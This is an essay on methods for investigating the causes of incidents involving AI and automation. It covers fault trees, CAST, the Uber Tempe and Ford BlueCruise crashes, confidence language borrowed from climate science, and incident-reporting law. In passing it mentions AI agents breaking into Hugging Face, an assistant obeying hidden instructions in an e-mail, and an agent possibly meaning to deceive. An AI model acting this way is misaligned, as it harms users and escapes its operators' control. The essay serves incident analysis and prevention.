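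The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for American military aviation, turns this picture into a checklist with four levels. Suppose a bank clerk approves a wrong transfer that the bank's AI assistant proposed. The approval is the unsafe act. The clerk's screen doesn't show the customer's original request, which is a precondition for the act. The supervisor tolerates clerks approving transfers without checking them, which is a failure of supervision. Management has halved the number of clerks since it bought the assistant, which is an organisational influence. Once investigators have classified a few hundred cases this way, they can see which levels recur.

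A fault tree works backwards from the harm through AND and OR gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs to fail, while an AND gate needs all of them to fail. Say the assistant proposes a wrong transfer if it misreads an account number, which happens once in 1,000 transfers, or obeys hidden instructions in an e-mail, which happens once in 2,000. The money leaves the bank only if a filter also misses the error (10% of the time) and a clerk approves the transfer (20%). The probability of a loss is then

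(0.001 + 0.0005) × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000 transfers. Without the filter it would be 30 in 100,000, so removing the filter has a probability ratio of 10. The multiplication assumes that the defences fail independently, and they often don't. If clerks come to rely on the filter and approve 80% of the errors it misses, the probability rises to 12 in 100,000 even though the filter is as good as before.

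Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to analyze accidents, including those in which nothing broke. A CAST analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on a mental model of what it controls. The analyst then asks why the controls that should have prevented the loss didn't, and why each person's decisions made sense to them at the time.

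In the bank, for instance, the filter may correctly confirm that an account exists, and the clerk may correctly approve transfers that have passed the filter. But the clerk wrongly believes the filter also compares the account with the customer's request, and nobody has corrected the clerk. An investigator looking for a broken part would find none, while one using CAST would identify the missing feedback.

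### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensor data and camera footage, including footage of the operator.

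| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet away |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | The car continues at almost 45 mph |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | The software predicts that she will stay put or travel along the next lane |
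| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | Bicycle in the car's path | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | A warning sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
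| 0.02 | Bicycle in the car's path | The operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software never identified her as crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for such crossings and they encountered them regularly.

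Uber had introduced the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that this rule wasn't the only problem. Braking at the software's maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18. But another setting limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been going about 35 mph at impact. Uber later changed both the rule and the limit.

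The operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's records showed no such use, and the streaming service's records showed that a television programme had been playing for the whole trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the same route 73 times before. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely because it seldom fails.

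Uber had also removed several defences. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, in under a year it had caught 18 operators using their phones. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

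The Board tested whether particular changes would have prevented the death. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, an attentive driver would have had up to 1.9 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its newer software also avoided the crash.

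Both companies had a stake in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a real car of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

An attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or better software would therefore each probably have prevented the death on its own. As with EchoLeak, the whole harm can be attributed to the absence of any one of them. The Board still had to choose a probable cause, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The last contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's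 insufficient oversight of testing.

The Board left the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian out of its probable cause. It expected a system under development to make such errors, and faulted Uber for not guarding against them. That is a sensible way to prevent further deaths, but someone who reads only the one-sentence probable cause would learn very little about why the car didn't brake.

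### Crashes in which nothing broke

In March 2026 the Board completed its investigation of two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. In 2024, cars using it ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) records no braking or steering by the drivers or the cars before impact. In both cases the car in front had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier.

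The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's entertainment screen. A camera monitored the driver's gaze, but a brief glance at the road reset its alarm, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting it off. In Philadelphia, where the driver was impaired and probably using a phone, the camera couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 20 mph (NTSB, 2026).

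Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax. This is compatible with the Board's criticism, because the camera and its alarm could work as designed and still fail to keep a driver's attention on the road. A CAST analyst would call this problem inadequate feedback.

The Board also had less evidence than in Tempe. Federal rules don't require cars with partial automation to record how the automation behaves in a crash, and Ford's routine data transmissions didn't include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. Manufacturers may therefore not learn of crashes they are supposed to report, which makes the official counts unreliable.

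A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the repair works. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a case that the road-safety regulator, a separate agency from the Board, opened in November. Waymo had updated its software because its driverless cars could pass stopped school buses, but most of the known violations happened after it finished the update. This suggests the repair may not have worked, but the regulator would also need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus before and after the update.

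### One labelling fault, analysed twice

Investigators can find different causes for the same incident depending on the method they use. Google Maps once started showing odd names for some American cities, such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The fault came from a dataset that Google had imported from the US Census Bureau, and no AI model was involved. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026), a talk to reliability engineers, compares an ordinary root cause analysis of the incident with one that uses CAST.

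The root cause analysis found two causes. The tool for evaluating new data couldn't detect wrong city names, and the import policy didn't say which states the specialists should check. The specialists had found no problems in four states, but six others contained misnamed cities. The proposed remedies included flagging unusual characters such as brackets, checking prominent cities and setting up a team to review important data.

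If the specialists had picked four of the 50 states at random, they would have had a 59% chance of missing all six faulty ones. They would have had to check 19 states for a 95% chance of including at least one. A sampling rule would have helped only if it required many more checks. A program that looked for brackets could have checked all 50 states at once.

The CAST analysis examined why the people involved had thought the controls were good enough. The team in charge of imports believed its policy would catch any problem, because errors in earlier data had tended to be spread evenly across the country. The team had never imported city names from the census before. The analysis also examined why Google took so long to undo the import. The engineers didn't know how widespread the problem was, and it was unclear whether they or the import team should act. The data had also grown over the years,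 and the checks had not kept up.

Barroso argues that explaining an accident as a chain of events encourages investigators to stop at a cause that is familiar, easy to fix or politically acceptable. It can also make prevention look simpler than it is. If the specialists had found the wrong names, their managers might have overruled them and published the data anyway.

CAST covered the slow response, which isn't among the two root causes. But a good root cause analysis could have covered it too, and Barroso's description of that method as "technical only" seems unfair, since one of the two causes was a gap in a policy. The talk gives no evidence that CAST's recommendations prevented more faults. The automatic check for brackets, which came from the root cause analysis, may have been the most useful remedy for this fault.

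### How well the methods work

If a method finds real causes, two analysts who use it on the same case should usually agree. The developers of HFACS report good agreement between trained analysts, but Olsen and Shorrock found in 2010 that analysts using an Australian military version often chose different categories for the same air traffic control incidents. Analysts generally agree more on broad levels, such as supervision, than on the detailed categories within them. The experts who looked for faulty steps in AI agents' runs also had trouble agreeing.

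*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect agreement for a new method of reviewing failures of AI in medicine. The method adapts the meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications without blaming anyone. Reviewers preserve the AI's input and output, reconstruct what happened, and classify the failure by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the remedy. Each remedy gets an owner and a deadline. If a hospital can't reconstruct a case because it kept no logs, the reviewers record the missing logs as a weakness to fix.

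In one of their cases, a patient with arthritis asks to renew her methotrexate prescription. Arthritis patients should take the drug weekly, but her pill bottle says daily, and the AI recommends a daily dose, which could kill her. The reviewers classify the mechanism as deference to a wrong outside source and propose an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug.

Two reviewers each classified five such cases in four ways and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence of reliability, because the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors and the cases were written to illustrate the method. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing in real hospitals. Agreement also wouldn't prove the mechanism was right. The reviewers could test the mechanism by running the same request many times with and without the wording on the pill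 bottle.

Hindsight is another source of error, because investigators always know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely, even though he had asked them to judge as if they didn't know.

The Tempe report contains a possible example. In a separate statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash predictable "except for the exact time and place". Yet Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in most of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents another vehicle had hit the test car. But researchers had studied automation complacency for decades, and the Board had linked it to a fatal 2016 crash, so Uber could reasonably have foreseen that some operators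 would stop paying attention. That is a weaker claim than Landsberg's. A fairer test would mix the 2017 plan for using a single operator with plans that led to no accident and ask experts which ones were dangerous.

Hochstein (2024), in *What if everybody did everything right?*, recommends assuming that everyone made the best decision they could with the information and incentives they had, and then asking how the incident could still have happened. This works well for the engineers who switched off Volvo's brakes, since the radar interference was a real problem. It works less well for an operator who watched television while driving, but it still draws attention to the tedium of the job and how rarely the company checked. Hochstein admits that he bases his preference for this approach on personal experience.

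Critics object to the phrase "root cause" because it suggests that an accident has one cause and that the search can stop there. They also say that root cause analysis leads to weak remedies. In 2017, Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 root cause analyses from an American teaching hospital and found that the most common remedies were training, changes to procedures and reminders of existing policy. The same kinds of accident kept happening. Uber's response to operators' phone use before the crash followed this pattern. It retrained nine of the 18 operators it caught and dismissed the rest, but didn't start checking all operators regularly.

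Defenders of root cause analysis reply that these faults come from poor practice. Root cause analysts often report several causes, as they did at Google. In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation published a revised method that ranks remedies by strength, with physical and automatic safeguards above training and warnings. It also requires someone to check whether the remedies worked. A hospital that never carries out the recommendations will also see accidents recur, however good its analysis was. CAST also takes more time and training than root cause analysis, and a company may not want to commit them to a minor fault.

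Flying has become much safer over the decades in which airlines and manufacturers have acted on investigators' reports, and this is the best argument for accident investigation. Investigations probably deserve much of the credit, but engines, navigation and pilot training also improved over the same period, so it is very hard to say how much.

### How much each factor mattered

Annex 13 defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Climate scientists also compare how likely an event is with and without a given factor, but accident investigators seldom put a number on the difference. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, the Board found that at the 45 mph speed limit the car's safety systems would have been "more likely" to warn the driver sooner or reduce the damage, but it didn't estimate how much more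 likely.

Volvo's 17 successes in 20 simulations don't establish an 85% probability of necessity for switching off the brakes, because Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possible movements and didn't draw them in proportion to how likely each one was. Since all 20 describe the same crash, they also don't show how much more dangerous the cars were in general without Volvo's brakes.

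For that, investigators need to study journeys that ended safely, and Uber had recordings of them. Suppose the Board had taken 200 moments when an operator had to brake late for a hazard and 200 random moments from ordinary driving. If operators were looking down in 40% of the late-braking moments and 10% of the ordinary ones, the odds of looking down would be six times as high in the first group (0.4/0.6 divided by 0.1/0.9). Looking down would then make late braking about six times as likely, provided operators who looked down weren't also more tired or working on harder routes.

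Organisational causes are harder to measure because a company has only one safety culture at a time. Uber's move from two operators to one comes closest to an experiment, because investigators could compare how often operators braked late before and after the change. But Uber introduced a new tablet at about the same time, and a single operator now had to look away from the road to use it. To separate the two effects, Uber would have had to run some cars with two operators and the tablet.

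## Choosing a method and wording the finding

Few investigators have the time or the data to try every method on one incident. Three questions narrow the choice:

1. Is there a rate to measure, or only one event? A rate allows comparisons between periods or groups of users. With one event, the investigator depends on the record of that run, unless replays or near misses can supply a rate.
2. Can anyone rerun the system? If the operator still has the weights, instructions, tools and saved state, an experiment will usually give better evidence than any analysis of old records.
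3. Are the candidate causes known? A regression can only divide a change among the causes on its list. Without a list, someone has to read transcripts and interview staff first.

| What the investigator has | Rerun possible | Rerun impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A rate and a list of causes | Release each change to a random group, or undo it on fixed test prompts | Regression on the pattern across users and dates |
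| A rate but no list | Search old versions, then split errors by subgroup | Split errors by subgroup and interview staff until there is a list |
| One event and a list of causes | Replay the run with one thing changed | Compare independent records and judge the contributing factors |
| One event and no list | Read the transcript for possible explanations, then test them by replay | Accident investigation |

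Some incidents belong in more than one cell. The Hugging Face intrusion was a single event, and OpenAI had locked away the main model, so outsiders had to work like accident investigators. But the agents' use of the message board could be measured as a rate, which OpenAI could compare across levels of reasoning effort. If a failure is still harming people, the operator should save the system's state and then roll the system back before choosing a method.

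Two sound methods can also seem to disagree. Suppose the share of the bank's conversations with a wrong answer has risen from 1% to 2%, and replays show that the new instructions raise errors on tax questions from 1% to 4%. If only 2% of conversations are about tax, the instructions have added 0.06 percentage points through those questions, or 6% of the rise. The replay correctly shows that the instructions can cause errors, but the other 94% of the rise is still unexplained.

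| | Climate detection and attribution | Machine-learning debugging | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the rate changed, and how much did each cause contribute? | Which change makes the failure stop? | What made this failure possible, and what would prevent another? |
| Data needed | A long baseline, and the dates and reach of each cause | Saved versions and examples of the failure | Records of the event, interviews, procedures |
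| Output | Shares or probability ratios, with intervals | A repair, and the component it points to | Findings, contributing factors, recommendations |
| Typical error | Blaming a listed cause for the effect of a missing one | Treating a fix that works as proof of the cause | Judging with hindsight, or stopping at a familiar cause |

### Confidence and likelihood

Climate scientists use two scales to describe how sure they are, and AI investigators could adopt both. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as a probability expressed in words. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%. Confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and how well different lines of evidence agree. It has five levels, from very low to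 very high, and is not a probability.

The separate confidence scale is useful because a statistical interval covers only some of what could be wrong. A regression may put a cause's share between 40% and 50%, but the interval doesn't allow for a cause that nobody listed. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty, and they reserve likelihood terms for findings that have high confidence. An investigator with a narrow interval and a doubtful list of causes should therefore report medium or low confidence and explain the doubt.

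Suppose the bank gives its assistant new instructions on 2 March for a random half of its customers. Over the next four weeks, 2.4% of 20,000 conversations under the new instructions contain a wrong answer, compared with 1.2% of 20,000 under the old ones. On 9 March a clerk approves a transfer that the assistant proposed, and a customer's savings go to the wrong account.

A sentence for the detected change could be:

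> The share of conversations with a wrong answer rose after 2 March by more than its normal variation (high confidence).

The finding doesn't include a cause. The overall share was 1.8%, after staying between 0.8% and 1.2% in the previous 13 four-week periods. If nothing had changed, the latest of the 14 periods would have had the highest share about 7% of the time. People often misread such a result as a 93% chance that the assistant got worse. High confidence would need further evidence, such as a similar rise on fixed test prompts.

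For the attributed share, the bank could write:

> Among customers who had the new instructions, those instructions very likely account for 43 to 56% of the wrong answers (best estimate 50%).

The random split justifies stating a likelihood here, because the two halves differ systematically only in their instructions. The interval is valid only if the conversations are independent. The share is a net figure, since the instructions may also have prevented some errors.

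For the lost savings, there is no number to give:

> The bank's decision in January to stop having a second clerk check transfers contributed to the loss of 9 March (medium confidence).

Former checkers say they compared account numbers with the customer's request, but nobody recorded how often they caught a mistake. When the direction of an effect is clear but its size isn't, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend stating a level of confidence without a number.

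The same result can sound weak or strong depending on which part of the interval comes first. Wehner correctly says both that people very likely caused at least half of global warming and that the best estimate is that they caused all of it. The bank should likewise print both "at least 43%" and "about half". It should also print figures beside words such as "very likely", because even specialists define these words differently. Wehner uses "very likely" to mean 95%, whereas the IPCC uses it for 90% or more.

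Some findings depend on others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a transcript is genuine and, if it is, a 90% chance that the agent meant to deceive. The transcript then supports only a 72% probability that the agent meant to deceive, which is "likely" rather than "very likely". A report should state the two judgements separately, so that readers can revise one if new evidence appears.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each team member write down a judgement before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They advise against using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. If the evidence is overwhelming, the finding needs no qualifier. For example, adding "very likely" to the statement that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would mislead readers.

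### Why shares can exceed 100%

Suppose customers lose money only if the assistant proposes a wrong transfer while the filter that should stop it is off. In one month, a technician has switched off the filter and a software update causes 100 wrong proposals, so customers lose money 100 times. They would have lost nothing without the update or with the filter on. Each cause therefore has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the two fractions add up to 200%.

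Each fraction is the share of losses the bank would have prevented by removing that cause alone. The same 100 losses count towards both fractions.

The separate fractions can add up to more than 100% even when neither cause is strictly necessary. If the update triples the risk of a loss, the missing filter quadruples it, and the two together multiply it by 12, then reversing the update would prevent 67% of losses and restoring the filter would prevent 75%. Those fractions add up to 142%, although doing both would prevent only 92%. The sum exceeds the joint fraction whenever the two causes together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone.

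For such causes, the report should state what each repair would have prevented alone and what the repairs would have prevented together. A pie chart would be wrong. If someone has to divide a bill, the report should name the rule used, such as the Shapley value or the terms of a contract.

### False alarms and missed effects

Investigators normally assume that a suspected cause had no effect until the evidence shows otherwise. In 2018 the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argued that climate scientists who work this way guard mainly against false alarms and so risk missing real effects. In their view, which error is worse depends on who will use the result and for what, so no purely scientific rule can settle it.

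If the bank compares two consecutive weeks of 10,000 conversations each, the usual 5% significance test will miss a rise in errors from 1.0% to 1.2% about 73% of the time. "No change found" is then very weak evidence that the error rate stayed the same, but a manager may read it as "no change". The default can also reward poor record-keeping. If a developer holds all the evidence and everyone presumes them blameless until it shows a fault, they have a reason to keep less of it.

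There is also a strong case against presuming an effect. In 2011 the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth proposed reversing the default, so that researchers would assume a human influence on the weather unless they could show there was none. Myles Allen defended the traditional default, which assumes no influence until one is shown. A reversed default is very hard to refute, because no data can exclude an effect too small to measure. For AI systems, it could also leave investigators with too many suspected causes. Claude Code, for example, had ten releases in nine days, and an investigator who presumed that each had done harm would still not know which one to undo.

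Besides, a false alarm about one cause often means missing another. If the bank wrongly blames its instructions and rewrites them, the real fault remains, and the bank will probably stop investigating.

Mastrandrea and colleagues say only that authors can frame findings to minimise either error, and that the choice affects what a report emphasises. For an AI incident, it seems better to set the standard of proof separately for each decision. Suppose the bank suspects a search tool from an outside supplier of causing wrong transfers. If it wrongly reports "no fault found", customers will lose another €2 million before anyone notices. Pausing a harmless tool for a week would cost €50,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability that the tool is at fault exceeds

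50,000/(50,000 + 2,000,000) ≈ 2.4%

If the bank publicly accuses the supplier and is wrong, it might lose €3 million in damages and a good supplier. If the bank keeps quiet and the supplier is at fault, the bank forgoes €500,000 in compensation. An accusation is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the supplier is at fault exceeds 3/3.5, or about 86%. At 30%, the bank should pause the tool but accuse nobody. It can reach both decisions only if the investigators report the 30% instead of rounding it to "fault" or "no fault".

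In practice the probability will be rough, and people may disagree about the costs. Lloyd and Oreskes would add that investigators make value judgements long before they estimate a probability, such as when they choose which causes to examine. That is a good reason to publish those choices, but the two thresholds are still different.

### Legal duties to report causes

By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. Most of these rules require developers to report an incident long before anyone could properly establish its cause.

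Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers, 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. "Probably" corresponds to a probability of necessity above one half. The cause can be indirect, as when a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. This standard is a but-for test, so it works poorly for redundant causes.

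The provider must also investigate without delay, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and edited logs as changes to consider. Rolling back to the last good version, an engineer's first instinct, could therefore require notice, though the draft mentions no need for permission.

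These duties have little practical effect so far. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions listed in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 yet. The guidance also still appears to be a draft, on which the European Commission took comments until 7 November 2025.

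Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provision, which doesn't mention causes. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Companies that sign it agree to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed, and to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code doesn't require them to estimate how much each cause contributed.

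OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the questions focus on the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies have made, so a company could answer all of them without knowing why its model misbehaved.

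California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers must briefly describe the incident and explain why it qualifies, but they don't have to find its cause. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the New York law's coverage depends on how much money and computing power went into training a model, so it may miss agents built on cheaper or open models. They also warn that reports will be unreliable without standards for analysing incidents afterwards.

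### Prevention and liability

A finding that justifies a preventive change may not be enough to win a lawsuit. Suppose a clearer screen for clerks would cut wrong transfers from 13 to 10 in every 100,000. The bank should install it. But the old screen's probability of necessity for any one wrong transfer is 1 − 10/13, or 23%, which is well short of the "more likely than not" standard that a customer suing over the screen would usually have to meet in a civil court. In a negligence case, the customer would also have to show that the bank had been careless, which a probability ratio cannot establish.

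Courts and safety investigations also differ in the evidence they can use. If a court relied on what people had told a no-blame safety investigation, later witnesses would be more guarded. American federal courts also generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. According to act legal, the Commission says for similar reasons that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

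Establishing liability sometimes requires less knowledge of the cause than preventing a recurrence does. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law a directive that makes producers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. If a case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the person has shown to be likely. A customer might therefore win compensation even though nobody has found the faulty component, but an engineer would still need to find it before repairing it.

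Insurers may soon want findings on what caused an AI incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim over an AI agent. Such a requirement would bring in money for investigations that otherwise wouldn't happen, but it would also give the policyholder a reason to prefer causes that the policy covers. Reporting the facts separately from the analysis, as aviation investigators do, would reduce that problem.
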